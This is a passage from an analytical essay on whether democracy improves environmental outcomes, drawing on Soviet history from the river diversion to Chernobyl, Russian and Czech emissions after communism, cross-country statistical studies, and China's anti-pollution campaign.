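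Aleksandr Yanshin, a vice-president of the Academy, then organised a group of scholars to check the ministry's case. Two young mathematicians, Lyubov and Mikhail Zelikin, obtained some of its 140 volumes and tested the forecasts of the Caspian's water level, on which much of the argument for the project depended. They used a pocket calculator that a visiting German student had brought.

After Gorbachev came to power, writers campaigned against the plan in the state-run press. In March 1986 the deputy head of the planning agency told reporters that the country could manage without the northern water. That August a joint decree of the party and the government stopped both planning and construction.

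In *Ecology and Politics*, the Soviet researchers Sokolov and Abalkina saw the decision as proof that the environmental movement had become a real political force. Its role was probably more modest, since the planners backed down before the Chernobyl accident and before the press had gained much freedom. The writers used official outlets, as Baikal's defenders had in the 1960s. The Los Angeles Times suggested that the project might have been doomed by its cost and by doubts about how well farms used the water. In April a Central Committee secretary rebuked the water ministry for poor preparation, and the ministry was also criticized for overspending.

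The effects of cost and protest are hard to separate here, because the critics argued largely about cost. They gave a leadership that needed to save money good reasons to save it on this project. In the rule's terms, the benefit B had come to look small, so even a weak penalty could change the decision.

Some groups also had less of a voice than others. The campaign defended northern fisheries and the ancient towns that the project would have flooded. Leaders in Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan wanted the water and lost, and the people living around the shrinking Aral Sea may have lost too.

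### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Ukraine. Glasnost was already official policy, but according to EBSCO, a reference publisher, the government kept the news out of the press for almost three days and told Western embassies only after the radioactive cloud had reached Sweden. Newspapers then printed radiation levels that were 1 percent or less of the true levels known to the authorities. A 1987 CIA study, *The Chernobyl' Accident*, credits international pressure with ending the blackout.

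*Political Fallout* (2017), a history of the emergency response, found that the civil defence organisation urged the government to inform people and move them out of danger, while the Communist Party and the KGB had other fears. The New Daily (2026) reports that the KGB and its East German counterpart worried mainly about their countries' reputations.

The leaders were themselves misinformed at first. In its first report to the Politburo, the energy ministry said that firefighters had put out the fire by 3:30 a.m., the core was cooling and nobody needed to evacuate the nearby city of Pripyat. The journalist Vladimir Gubarev later wrote to the Central Committee that the radiation danger in Pripyat had been clear within an hour, but that local officials could do nothing without orders from Moscow. He blamed secrecy and incompetence for needless deaths, especially among firefighters.

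*Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), from the National Security Archive, includes secret minutes of the group the Politburo set up to manage the crisis. On 6 May the group heard that hospitals had admitted 3,454 people, 367 of them with radiation sickness. By 12 May, 10,198 people were in hospital for examination or treatment. Between those dates, the health ministry raised the permitted radiation dose for the population tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases. Governments do relax such limits in emergencies, but the people exposed in this case could not find out about the change or object to it.

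Contaminated meat reached people much farther away. In August 1986 cold stores held about 10,000 tonnes of it, and officials expected another 30,000 by the end of the year. A paper attached to the minutes recommended distributing the meat as widely as possible across the country and mixing it into sausages and tinned food, one part to ten parts of clean meat. This would have lowered the dose each person received, but it would also have spread the harm over millions of people who had no reason to complain because they didn't know about it.

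Information about Chernobyl came out slowly. In November 1988 the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov wrote to Gorbachev to complain that officials were obstructing a nuclear engineer's publication on the accident, according to another part of the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl*. According to Time's *The Chernobyl Cover-Up*, *Moscow News*, one of the boldest papers of the period, eventually ran a discussion headlined "The Big Lie", in which party officials, journalists and legislators accused the health minister and other prominent figures by name. The secret minutes became public only after the party lost power. In December 1991 Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist elected to the Soviet parliament, noticed staff loading the deputies' archives into cars. The parliament's copying centre turned her away, so she copied the minutes at the offices of the newspaper *Izvestia*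 and published them in 1992.

The accident also makes the before-and-after comparison harder to interpret, because people who protested in 1988 had lived through Chernobyl and could also read newspapers that were unavailable to them in 1984. bne IntelliNews' *A green revolution brought the USSR down* quotes Gorbachev's later statement that Chernobyl "opened the possibility of much greater freedom of expression". If he was right, the accident helped cause the freedom whose effect on the environment is in question.

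### What protesters could stop

The next reactor to draw a large protest was at Ignalina in Lithuania, where the Soviet government was building a larger reactor alongside two of the Chernobyl type. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Lesson for Greens in Baltics* (1991), some 15,000 people formed a "living ring" around the site in 1988, and Moscow agreed to halt all new construction. The protest may not have been the only reason for the halt. Draugas, a Lithuanian-American newspaper, describes a rally before 20 July that year where the crowd heard that the government had already cut funding for further construction.

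That September, tens of thousands of Lithuanians and Latvians joined hands along the coast to protest against pollution of the Baltic Sea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Latvians, Lithuanians Protest Baltic Pollution*. In Estonia, protests blocked a plan to expand the mining of phosphorite, a rock used for fertiliser. The plan threatened a forested national park and local drinking water. Students joined the official May Day parade in yellow shirts that read "Phosphorus – no thanks", according to Unbias the News' *Why the Kremlin still fears the legacy of Soviet eco-warriors*. Latvians also stopped a dam on the Daugava river.

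People in the Baltic republics had little to lose by opposing these projects. Moscow took the profits, and most of the workers were migrants, mainly Russians, who lived in separate new towns. Many protesters also wanted fewer Russians, or independence. One Latvian activist, asked in Washington whether the number of non-Latvian workers affected which projects his movement fought, answered, "Definitely." Environmental protest was safer than nationalist protest because officials at first thought it was harmless.

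Russians protested at home too. In February 1989, people in more than 100 towns and cities demonstrated against the Volga–Chogray canal, a remaining part of the river diversion scheme. The water ministry had been looking for new projects to keep its staff and budget, and its sector employed almost 2 million people. The government eventually dropped the canal, which Unbias the News attributes to public disapproval and a lack of money. A geologist on the environmental commission in the Siberian city of Irkutsk told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that opposition had stopped a huge power station after tens of thousands of people signed petitions.

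*Environmental Issues in Russia* (Henry and Douhovnikoff, 2008) cites a count of 60 nuclear power projects that the green movement had forced the government to cancel by 1991. The cancellations are strong evidence of the movement's political influence but poor evidence that the air became cleaner. Some of the electricity would have to come from coal, oil or gas instead, and coal smoke kills people even when there is no accident.

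Existing factories were harder to deal with. The steel city of Nizhny Tagil released 700,000 tonnes of toxic substances a year, and drivers sometimes needed headlights at noon. After 10,000 people demonstrated there in April 1988, the government closed ten factories and began criminal investigations of more than ten others, Time reported. This was a much bigger response than the doctor in Iskitim had received for his lung screenings.

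In Kaliningrad in 1989, 16-year-old Vladimir Slivyak and his friends protested in the streets over the Pregolya river, which stank in summer and was full of dead fish. They failed to get it cleaned up, but they founded an organisation, Ecodefense, and campaigned against a paper mill, one of the main polluters, until it closed in 2007. Cancelling the diversion took one decree and saved the government money, whereas closing the mill would have eliminated jobs and reduced paper production, and cleaning it up would have required money the state did not have.

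The Baltic greens soon faced the same problem after independence. By October 1991 some of them were in government, and they left Ignalina's two working reactors running because Lithuania and its neighbours needed the electricity. Dainis Ivans, who had fought Soviet pollution as a journalist and was now vice-chairman of Latvia's parliament, explained that two years earlier Latvians had earned nothing from their paper factories and wanted them closed, but that they now needed the paper. Latvia also planned to resume the ammonia shipments through the port of Ventspils that the greens thought they had stopped. Independence had raised b, the share of the benefit that reached the people making the decision, and an elected government took up projects that its own members had opposed.

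### The State Committee of 1988

In January 1988 the Soviet leadership adopted a resolution on the "radical amelioration" of nature protection and set up a State Committee for Environmental Protection, outside the industrial ministries, with the power to review the environmental effects of every new project. Scientists had wanted such a body for almost three decades. Russia set up a committee for water in 1960, but a year later the government also put it in charge of irrigation, and by 1964 it no longer existed. In 1965 the head of the weather service offered to take over water monitoring, arguing that his service neither used nor polluted water. The water ministry, which used and polluted water, kept the job because it had allies in the party leadership.

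In August 1991, three years after the resolution, The Christian Science Monitor's *Greening of the USSR* judged that the new committee had brought "practically no positive change". The article argued that it was absurd to expect the state to control itself when it owned the factories. The committee depended on the same agencies that damaged the environment to raise output. When planners tried to deal with some of the worst polluters, they disrupted supplies to other factories.

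This is a critic's verdict, without emissions figures, on a body that had existed for only three years, but other evidence supports it. Sokolov and Abalkina, who were hopeful about the reforms, noted that a new law had freed state enterprises from much day-to-day interference by higher officials, including supervision of their pollution. So the state was loosening one of its controls on pollution just as people were learning far more about it. The courts did not replace that control, because citizens could not sue a plant directly and had to go through local government.

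People learned more about the environment after censorship eased. The government published its first report on the state of the environment in 1989. In 1990 the popular weekly *Argumenty i Fakty* listed 33 cities with air far dirtier than the standards allowed, and many readers wrote in to ask why their own cities were missing. The paper later admitted that the list should have had more than 100. In some regions, poll respondents ranked repairing the environment ahead of food shortages, housing and health care.

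Residents of Kirishi, where a synthetic protein plant had given many people asthma, organised against the plant and an unresponsive local government. Henry and Douhovnikoff cite research finding that local environmental policies improved somewhat in the 1990s. The movement then faded, partly because of this success and partly because people were struggling to make a living.

### Emissions after communism

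Total emissions equal output multiplied by emissions per unit of output. By some estimates, Russia's GDP fell by 40 percent after communism. If emissions per unit also fell by a hypothetical 5 percent, total emissions would drop to 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 of their old level. The shrinking economy alone would account for 40 points of that 43 percent fall.

Russia's actual record looks much like this. Cherp, Kopteva and Mnatsakanian, in *Economic transition and environmental sustainability*, found that air pollution fell substantially between 1991 and 1999, largely because the economy shrank. Pollution per unit of output fell only slightly because, although individual industries became cleaner, dirty ones such as metal smelting and oil production made up a growing share of industry. Another study, which Henry and Douhovnikoff cite, found that pollution per unit of output rose. Russian statistics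 understated both output and pollution, so nobody can say exactly how much of the fall in pollution came from the shrinking economy, but on either study's findings, environmental policy can explain little of it. Water quality barely improved even though discharges of polluted water fell by about a third.

Industrial emissions rose again as the economy recovered between 1999 and 2006, as Romanov (2008) found in *Economic restructuring and air pollution in Russia in 1999-2006*. They rose more slowly than output, mainly because factories had become more productive.

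Russia had competitive elections and a lively press for much of the 1990s, and its 1993 constitution gave every citizen the right to a favourable environment and to compensation for damage. But enforcement was weak. Pollution charges cost firms less than new equipment, and firms left about 35 percent of the charges unpaid in 1996. According to Lubin's *Environmental Challenges in the NIS*, authorities across the former Soviet Union either failed to collect fines or let inflation make them meaningless. Environmentalists struggled to get basic information or an impartial hearing in court. The public had also turned to other worries. In a 1993 poll, 88 percent of Russians called the national environment bad or fairly bad, but only 9 percent thought it was the country's most important problem.

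The State Committee became a full ministry in 1991 and a committee again in 1996. In May 2000 President Vladimir Putin abolished it and gave its work to the Ministry of Natural Resources, whose main job was exploiting those resources. When campaigners then collected signatures for a referendum against importing other countries' spent nuclear fuel, the election commission ruled that they had too few. Russia has since closed off most of the channels that opened under Gorbachev. The government labelled Ecodefense a "foreign agent" in 2014, and 35 environmental groups now have that label. Althier, Tysiachniouk and Kotilainen (2026) draw on 34 interviews with activists and organisations to describe how the state has promoted its own environmental groups since invading Ukraine in 2022.

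The Czech Republic also went through a deep recession, but by the end of the 1990s its economy had regained roughly its former size. Over the same decade, emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and particles from large plants fell by 74 percent or more, as Ščasný, Ang and Rečka (2019) report in *Decomposition Analysis of Air Pollutants During the Transition and Post-Transition Periods*, so the recession cannot explain the fall. A shift away from heavy industry explains some of it. The energy sector's share of GDP halved, from 8 to 4 percent, and emissions would have halved if they had followed that share. The rest, very roughly another halving, must have come from cleaner fuel, filters and better machinery. Emissions then held steady through the 2000s while the economy grew by more than 40 percent.

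Policy contributed a good deal to this. A 1991 clean-air law gave existing large plants until the end of 1998 to meet new limits, and the country adopted strict environmental rules to join the European Union in 2004. In the rule's terms, the EU imposed a high c, a penalty for damage set from above, which Moscow never did consistently. But the Czechs also had working courts, more money and closer ties to Western firms than Russia had, and we can't tell from one country which of these mattered most. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, thought that pollution fell faster than output where market reforms went furthest, but Cherp and colleagues found little evidence of such a direct link.

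Russia had both elections and a free press in the 1990s, so neither explains the contrast by itself. The Soviet evidence is strongest for the narrower claim that once people could publish and assemble, they stopped some new projects within a year or two, especially projects that the state could no longer afford and that brought local people few benefits. Cleaning up existing ones took money, courts that would hear complaints, and a regulator independent of the polluter. Lithuania shut Ignalina's two old reactors in 2004 and 2009 because the European Union had made their closure a condition of membership and helped to pay for it.

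## What comparisons between countries show

Russia and the Czech Republic differed in so many ways in the 1990s that comparing them cannot show how much their elections mattered. Researchers have tried to account for some of these differences statistically by comparing a hundred or more countries on air, water, forests, wildlife and the climate. The evidence that democracy helps is strongest for pollution that makes local people ill. Studies of forests and carbon dioxide have produced conflicting results.

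### How researchers compare countries

Many recent studies measure democracy with data from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which relies on some 3,700 experts on individual countries. Its electoral democracy index runs from 0 to 1. A country scores high if most adults can vote, parties and associations can operate freely, elections are free of fraud, and the results decide who governs. In *Does democracy really improve environmental quality?*, Acheampong, Opoku and Dzator (2022) give an average of 0.44 for 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa between 2000 and 2015, with scores ranging from about 0.09 to 0.84. Older studies often use the ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation, which run from 1 (freest) to 7, or the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to +10.

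The researcher then picks an environmental measure, such as the soot in city air, and fits an equation like this one:

pollution = a + β × democracy + γ × income + δ × income² + other factors

Here β is the difference in pollution associated with one more point of democracy among otherwise similar countries. The squared term allows for the "environmental Kuznets curve", a pattern described by the economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger in which some kinds of pollution rise as poor countries grow and then fall once they are rich.

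Comparisons between democracies and autocracies have to account for income, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose soot in rich countries averages 20 units under democracy and 25 under autocracy, and in poor countries 50 and 55. If eight in ten democracies are rich but only two in ten autocracies are, the average democracy has 26 units of soot and the average autocracy 49. The gap between these averages is 23 units, but the gap between democracies and autocracies of similar income is only 5.

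Controlling for income has a drawback too. If democracy makes a country richer, and the country then spends the money on cleaner air, that part of democracy's benefit ends up in the income terms and β comes out too small.

Coal deposits, climate and history can bias the comparison in the same way as income, and researchers cannot list everything that might matter. Many therefore give each country its own baseline, called a fixed effect. β then depends only on changes within countries, such as whether Spain's air improved after Spain became democratic. This removes the influence of anything about a country that stays the same. It also discards most of the evidence, because few countries change regime in a given decade. When a regime does change, the effect on pollution may be slow to appear, because a power station built under a dictator may run for thirty years under his elected successors.

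Another approach is to look for something that pushes a country towards democracy without affecting its pollution in any other way. *Are autocracies bad for the environment?*, a study of 150 countries, uses waves of democratization in the surrounding region. But such waves usually bring other changes too. The one that crossed Eastern Europe after 1989 also brought markets and a shift away from heavy industry, which reduced pollution independently of democracy.

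Autocracies tend to publish less environmental data. One well-known set of river measurements contains a single reading for nickel from a country with low political freedom, the Philippines in 1982. If the dirtiest autocracies report nothing, the ones left in the data make autocracy look cleaner than it is. Gaps also shrink the samples. Acheampong and colleagues cover 46 countries over 16 years, which should give 736 yearly observations, but their main equation for carbon dioxide uses 317. Satellite measurements have helped in recent years because they don't depend on what governments choose to report.

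### Air and water

The river measurements come from *Freedom, growth, and the environment* (Barrett and Graddy, 2000), one of the first large studies of the question. Economists widely believed that rich countries become cleaner because their citizens demand it. If so, Barrett and Graddy reasoned, pollution should also depend on whether citizens are free to make demands. They combined the data behind Grossman and Krueger's curve, from monitoring stations in cities and river basins around the world, with Freedom House's ratings of civil freedoms (the press, assembly, association) and political freedoms (fair elections, an opposition that can win). They averaged the ratings over four years because policies take time to work.

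At the same income, freer countries had less sulphur dioxide, less smoke and fewer heavy particles in their city air. The effect was largest for sulphur dioxide. A repressive country near the peak of the curve, with an income of roughly $4,200 per person in 1985 prices, could expect to reduce sulphur dioxide at least as much by becoming freer as by becoming richer.

In the 1998 working paper of the same title, Barrett and Graddy gave each country its own baseline. The results for sulphur dioxide and heavy particles held up, but the result for smoke weakened. Low freedom was associated with about 33 micrograms more heavy particles per cubic metre of air, though the margin of error runs from about 8 to 58.

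They think this test is too strict. Repressive states often subsidise energy and concentrate their industry, and a country fixed effect treats these policies as permanent characteristics of the country. But a government can keep such policies partly because nobody is free to object. For example, controlling for the Soviet Union's planning system would also exclude some of the environmental harm that occurred because people could not object.

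The results for water were less consistent. Freer countries had fewer faecal bacteria in their rivers, but freedom made no clear difference to oxygen levels, two measures of organic waste, or nitrates. Faecal bacteria spread cholera and typhoid, whereas low oxygen mostly harms fish. Nitrates come largely from fertiliser, which even rich countries had done little to regulate. The pattern fits the idea that people press officials hardest about pollution that makes them ill.

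Barrett and Graddy saw a problem with that explanation, because treating sewage to remove bacteria should also raise the oxygen level. The result for faecal bacteria also disappeared when they repeated the test on a smaller set of readings. The air results are therefore better evidence than the water results. Acheampong and colleagues cite a later study of 107 cities in 46 countries that also found less sulphur dioxide, smoke and suspended particles where there was more democracy. It covers 1971 to 1992, so it probably overlaps a good deal with the earlier data.

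*Elections and Local Environmental Public Goods, 2000-2020* (Martinez-Alvarez, 2024), a newer draft working paper, examines deaths from air pollution. It follows about 2,300 cities in countries that moved towards or away from democracy and in neighbouring countries, assuming that neighbours are alike in most other respects. It measures changes against each city's own baseline. A rise of 0.1 in the electoral democracy index was associated with about 0.6 fewer deaths a year from fine particles per 100,000 people, or about 1 percent of the worldwide city average of 59. Deaths from ozone and nitrogen dioxide also fell.

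Epidemiologists calculate deaths from air pollution using pollution levels and the health of the population, rather than counting them directly, so the figure can fall because people have become healthier while the air has stayed the same. Brownsville in Texas and neighbouring Matamoros in Mexico have almost the same level of fine particles, yet the calculated death rate is 15.5 per 100,000 in Brownsville and 11.5 in Matamoros. In the same paper, electing a left-wing government was followed by more deaths from air pollution with no change in the pollution itself. Some of democracy's apparent benefit may therefore come from better health care rather than cleaner air.

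### Forests and wildlife

Martinez-Alvarez ran a similar test on forests, using satellite images of land within 100 kilometres of a border. Changes in democracy were not clearly linked to the loss of tree cover. The estimates showed slightly more loss as countries became more democratic, but they were well within the margin of error.

Earlier studies disagree on whether more democratic countries do less environmental damage. Quan Li and Rafael Reuveny (2006), whose work Acheampong and colleagues summarise, examined 143 countries between 1961 and 1998 and found that the more democratic ones did less damage. Their measures included carbon dioxide, nitrogen dioxide, organic pollution in water, land degradation and deforestation, though the deforestation result covers 134 countries between 1980 and 2000. Manus Midlarsky (1998) had found faster deforestation in more democratic countries, based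 on 75 countries in the 1980s.

*Linking democracy and biodiversity conservation* (Rydén, Zizka and colleagues, 2019) collects 58 studies that compare more than two countries and sorts them by result. The table shows the three measures with the clearest counts.

| Measure | Democracy does better | Democracy does worse | Mixed | No link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deforestation | 5 | 9 | 17 | 6 |
| Protected areas | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
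| Threatened species | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

A count like this gives small studies as much weight as large ones, and studies that share countries and years are not independent, so nine against five is weak evidence that democracy harms forests. The contrast between forests and protected areas is more interesting. A government creates a protected area by declaring one, which can be cheap and popular, but keeping loggers and ranchers out is expensive and may lose votes. Rydén and colleagues point out that the size of a country's protected areas shows what it has promised, and its wildlife may still be disappearing.

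Many of the mixed results depend on the region. One study covering 1972 to 1991 linked democracy to faster deforestation in Latin America and Africa and to slower deforestation in Asia. Another linked it to shrinking forest in Brazil and to growing forest in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines. In other studies democracy helped only where the state was capable or, as Gaarder and Vadlamannati found, where people were richer. The rule for a single project may explain why forests are harder to protect than air. Clearing a forest gives nearby voters land and jobs, so the politician who allows it may gain more support (a higher b) than he loses, whereas making a city's air worse wins a politician little support.

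A few studies found that forests shrank fastest in countries partway between autocracy and democracy. In these studies, early moves towards democracy reduced forest cover and later moves restored some of it. Researchers have proposed a similar "democratic Kuznets curve" for the environment in general, but Baragwanath and Gulzar found little support for it when they tested it with new data.

Threatened species are an especially difficult measure because the lists change slowly and a species may take decades to die out. In one comparison of 140 countries, democracy was associated with fewer threatened animals and plants, but only at higher levels of development.

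### Carbon dioxide

Results for carbon dioxide can vary widely by region, as the African study by Acheampong and colleagues shows. Across all 46 countries, a rise of 0.1 in the electoral democracy index went with about 0.7 percent more emissions in the same year. That increase is tiny, but the model carries most of one year's change into the next, so a lasting rise of 0.1 would eventually add about 12 percent. In West Africa, the same rise in the index went with 3.4 percent more emissions in the first year. Emissions fell with democracy in central, eastern and southern Africa, though the first-year fall in southern Africa was 1.1 percent, barely distinguishable from zero.

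Acheampong and colleagues suggest that West Africa does worse because it is the most democratic of the three regions, which gives lobbyists more influence. But the estimate for West Africa rests on only 91 observations, so the result may be due to chance. Another possible explanation is wider access to electricity. Martinez-Alvarez cites research by the political scientist Brian Min showing that more people have access to electricity in democracies. A family that replaces its kerosene lamps with electric light may add to national emissions while breathing cleaner air at home. Rising emissions are therefore weak evidence of environmental neglect in countries that emit very little to begin with.

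Studies with more countries tend to favour democracy, with conditions. In *The limits of democracy in tackling climate change*, Povitkina (2018) used data on 144 countries from 1970 to 2011 and again argued that corruption limits democracy's benefits. In *Can democracy protect lower income countries from becoming pollution havens*, Bernauer and colleagues (2025) looked at countries outside the OECD between 1990 and 2019. Trade and foreign investment tended to raise these countries' emissions, and democratic institutions offset this by about 0.14 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person. The same group found in its study of offshoring that rich democracies have moved some pollution abroad, which partly explains why their own records look better.

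Researchers disagree about how to interpret these comparisons. Bernauer and Böhmelt (2025), in *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy?*, call the evidence that democracies do better on climate "quite robust". Baragwanath and Gulzar, whose review covers the environment as a whole, see a weak link at best. These conclusions are closer than they sound, because much of the evidence that democracies do better on climate concerns the policies they adopt, and Bernauer and Böhmelt say that these policies are only beginning to reduce emissions. They also think that hardly any democracy is doing enough to reach net zero by 2050.

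Baragwanath and Gulzar also conclude that democracy is too coarse a category, which helps to explain why the studies conflict. Two countries can both score 0.8 on the index even if one has honest inspectors and a strong green movement and the other has neither. Autocracies can differ just as much, and China's recent improvements are far from typical of the group. A single β averages over all these countries, so it depends heavily on which ones are in the sample.

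### When a democracy weakens

If democracy protects the climate, climate outcomes should worsen when countries become less democratic. Bernauer and Böhmelt tested this on 160 countries between 1991 and 2022. They defined autocratization as a fall of at least 0.1 in the electoral democracy index, which was unlikely to be due to errors in the scores. An episode of autocratization ended if the score stagnated for four years or rose by at least 0.02 in one year.

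They measured climate policy by the number of policies each country adopted per year, using a database of more than 6,000 laws, targets and strategies. They also looked at greenhouse gas emissions per person. Their three statistical methods all extend difference-in-differences. Each uses country-years without autocratization to predict what would have happened in the backsliding countries if democracy had not declined there, then compares the prediction with what happened.

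None of the three methods detected an effect. In the first, backsliding countries adopted roughly 2 percent more policies than predicted, with a margin of error from 6 percent fewer to 12 percent more. Their emissions were half a percent higher than predicted, with a margin from half a percent lower to 1.5 percent higher. The other two methods gave similar averages, but their margins for emissions were wider, up to 3 or 4 percent either way.

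Bernauer and Böhmelt then varied the test. They counted only certain kinds of policy, used carbon dioxide or the ecological footprint instead of all greenhouse gases, and looked at right-wing governments alone. They also tried five other definitions of autocratization, each for both policies and emissions. One of those ten estimates came close to statistical significance, with emissions 0.8 percent higher. At the threshold they used, about one in ten estimates would come that close by chance.

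The study therefore suggests that a large immediate effect on emissions is unlikely. It is much less informative about policy, because it counts the policies governments adopt but not the ones they dismantle. A government that adopts two climate policies in a year and repeals five gets the same score as one that adopts two and repeals none. A government's score also doesn't fall if it keeps every law but stops paying its inspectors. Bernauer and Böhmelt acknowledge that autocratization may weaken climate policy in ways this count misses, such as underfunding, regulatory rollback and selective enforcement.

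OpenGlobalRights' commentary *Anti-green authoritarianism* describes such dismantling. It argues that autocrats elected over the past decade, on the left as well as the right, have often weakened legal protection for the environment and for the people who defend it. Its starkest example is Brazil under Jair Bolsonaro. The commentary draws on selected cases, so it cannot show how common this is. But the main emissions figures in Bernauer and Böhmelt's study would not have shown the damage either, because they leave out carbon from changes in land use, including forest clearing.

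A further difficulty is that emissions change slowly, because in any year they depend mostly on the cars, furnaces and power stations that were there the year before. Few backsliding episodes last long enough to show what happens after ten or fifteen years. Bernauer and Böhmelt also advise caution because the data stop in 2022, before the latest attempts to undo federal climate policy in the United States.

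Their main model also shows no clear link between a country's emissions and its level of democracy, which the model includes as a separate control. The finding of "no effect" is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because the test does not detect the benefit that autocratization is supposed to remove. Either democracy has little effect on emissions within a country over a few decades, or the effect is too slow for this kind of study to detect.

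### Which parts of democracy matter

Von Stein studied elections, civil liberties and political constraints separately instead of treating democracy as a single category. Political constraints are the courts, legislatures and other bodies that can block a leader. As the first section described, her results for elections and civil liberties depended on what citizens wanted and which groups held power. She expected constraints to slow any change in environmental policy, good or bad, since a court that can delay a carbon tax can also delay its repeal. The evidence for this was limited. Similarly, a study of 130 countries in Rydén and colleagues' review found that countries with better elections protected a larger share of their land and sea between 1990 and 2005, while constraints on leaders made no difference.

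The effects of different parts of democracy are hard to separate because countries that have one part usually have the others. In Barrett and Graddy's data, the correlation between civil and political freedoms was about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect correlation. If nearly every country with a free press also has free elections, researchers cannot tell statistically which of them reduces air pollution, so Barrett and Graddy combined the two kinds of freedom. Acheampong and colleagues tried five V-Dem indices: electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative and egalitarian democracy. Across the whole African sample, higher scores on each index were associated with slightly higher carbon dioxide emissions, and the differences between the five associations were smaller than the margins of error.

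Some studies nevertheless single out particular parts of democracy. The AlphaGalileo press release *Empowering People, Saving the Planet* describes research that supports direct democracy. According to that research, an emphasis on individual rights can hinder emission taxes and production bans, while free expression and courts that restrain the executive have weaker effects, mainly in wealthier countries. Two studies cited by Acheampong and colleagues found lower carbon dioxide emissions where the press was freer. One covered ten countries with a very free press and the other covered seven emerging economies, so they provide little evidence about other countries.

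The findings on environmental groups are more useful because they suggest how rights might work. A study in Rydén and colleagues' review found that, in 65 developing countries between 1990 and 2005, political rights and civil liberties were associated with larger protected areas, especially where there were more environmental organisations per person. Other research in the review found that such organisations were associated with less deforestation in more democratic countries. Both results are correlations, and countries that care more about nature may simply have more environmental groups, parks and trees. But the results are consistent with the Soviet experience before and after people were free to organise for themselves.

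## China: cleaner air without elections

China's people cannot vote out their national government, and the state censors the press. Yet China has cleaned its air so quickly that it accounts for the entire fall in global particulate pollution since 2014, according to *China’s air quality policies have swiftly reduced pollution, improved life expectancy* (2025), by the Air Quality Life Index (AQLI). The AQLI is a University of Chicago project that converts pollution into years of life lost. Soviet leaders rarely penalized officials for pollution. China's leaders have done so much more, but ordinary people's complaints have also contributed to the cleanup.

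### Air pollution since 2013

Air pollution is usually measured by PM2.5, the concentration of particles up to 2.5 micrometres across, which are small enough to enter the bloodstream. In 2013, when 74 major cities began publishing real-time readings, they averaged 72 micrograms per cubic metre, according to Tsinghua University's *When the New National Standards Meet the 15th Five-Year Plan*. The national limit was 35, and only three of the cities met it. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) reports that Beijing averaged 89.5. Public criticism reached a new high, and in 2014 Premier Li Keqiang declared a "war against pollution" at the annual meeting of the legislature.

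By 2025 Beijing's average had dropped by 70 percent, to 27.0, with a single day of heavy pollution all year, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Records Blue Skies on 95.3% of Days in 2025* (2026). China's State Council (2026) gives a national average of 28. Comparing that with the 72 of 2013 would exaggerate the national improvement, because the newer figure covers well over 300 cities, many of them smaller and probably cleaner to begin with. AFP's *China has slashed air pollution, but the 'war' isn't over* cites AQLI's estimate of a smaller national fall, 41 percent in the decade from 2014, which added 1.8 years to average life expectancy. AQLI relies mainly on satellite data, so its estimate depends much less on the honesty of Chinese officials.

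China's average PM2.5 level in the first nine months of 2026 was 24.9 micrograms per cubic metre, down 3.9 percent on a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *前三季度全国PM2.5平均浓度同比下降3.9%* (2026). The full-year figure will probably be higher because it will include the start of winter, when cold weather traps smog. In the industrial region around Beijing, PM2.5 rose by 12.1 percent, to 37.0. The World Health Organization's guideline is 5. *China H1 2026 Air quality review* (2026), by the energy and clean air research group CREA, estimates that about 156,000 fewer people would die each year if every city met China's interim limit of 30.

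The anti-pollution campaign was not the only cause of cleaner air. Dialogue Earth's *China’s air pollution control enters ‘deep water’ phase* attributes the gains since 2020 mainly to a long slump in construction and the growth of clean energy. In 2025, cement output fell by 6.9 percent and steel output by 4.4 percent. Lower output also helped clean the air in Russia in the 1990s, though China's economy as a whole has kept growing. The improvement before 2020 is better evidence for the campaign, because the property boom was still consuming huge amounts of steel and cement then.

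### How the central government controls local officials

Local regulators enforce China's pollution standards, and local politicians can determine whether a regulator's career succeeds or fails. The central government sets numerical targets and uses them to evaluate local officials. Its plan for 2021–25 required the region around Beijing to cut PM2.5 by 20 percent, and the region cut it by 36.7 percent.

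Politicians also want growth. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, report that local politicians often give regulators unofficial orders not to disturb production or jobs, which in practice means going easy on important local firms. Some targets are missed altogether. Emissions of volatile organic compounds, which come largely from petrol cars and the chemical industry and help to form PM2.5, were supposed to fall by at least 10 percent between 2020 and 2025, but by 2024 they had risen by 7.9 percent.

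Targets also give officials a reason to lie. Like the Soviet ministries, Chinese cities that ran their own air monitors could report cleaner air than they had. The central government began automating the monitoring in 2014. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares the pollution that cities reported just before and just after the day their monitoring became automatic. Actual pollution should be about the same just before and after that day, so a sudden jump in the readings indicates how much officials had been underreporting.

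Across 654 such comparisons, reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) jumped by 35 percent after the switch to new monitors and stayed there. On average, cities had been hiding about a quarter of their pollution, reporting 100 units of PM10 for every 135 in the air. Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer and more polluted cities. People also searched online for face masks and air filters more often after the switch, which suggests that the false figures had led them to protect themselves too little. Because the earlier figures were too low, official data that span the switch will understate how much the air improved.

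The jump is strong evidence that manipulation fell, but not that it stopped. Lazar and Wallace write in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* (2025) that officials switch monitors off when particle levels spike, or place them where the air is clean.

The central government also sends its own inspectors. It piloted the inspections in Hebei province in 2015 and has since inspected every mainland province three times. At a press conference described in Beijing Youth Daily's *生态环境部：全国PM2.5平均浓度同比下降6.2%* (2026), the environment minister said that the inspectors had publicly exposed 349 cases, assigned 6,475 remedial tasks and handled more than 380,000 public complaints. These totals measure the inspectors' activity, not how much pollution they prevented.

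People can also complain to local regulators. In 2006 the environment ministry set up a national hotline, 12369, and between 2017 and 2019 the hotline and its website received 1.86 million complaints. The central government later required every city's environmental agency to open social media accounts, including on Weibo, a Twitter-like platform. Chinese law protects such complaints, at least when they concern a particular polluter rather than the government's policies. The central government learns from the complaints what its subordinates are neglecting, and officials can settle them before people protest.

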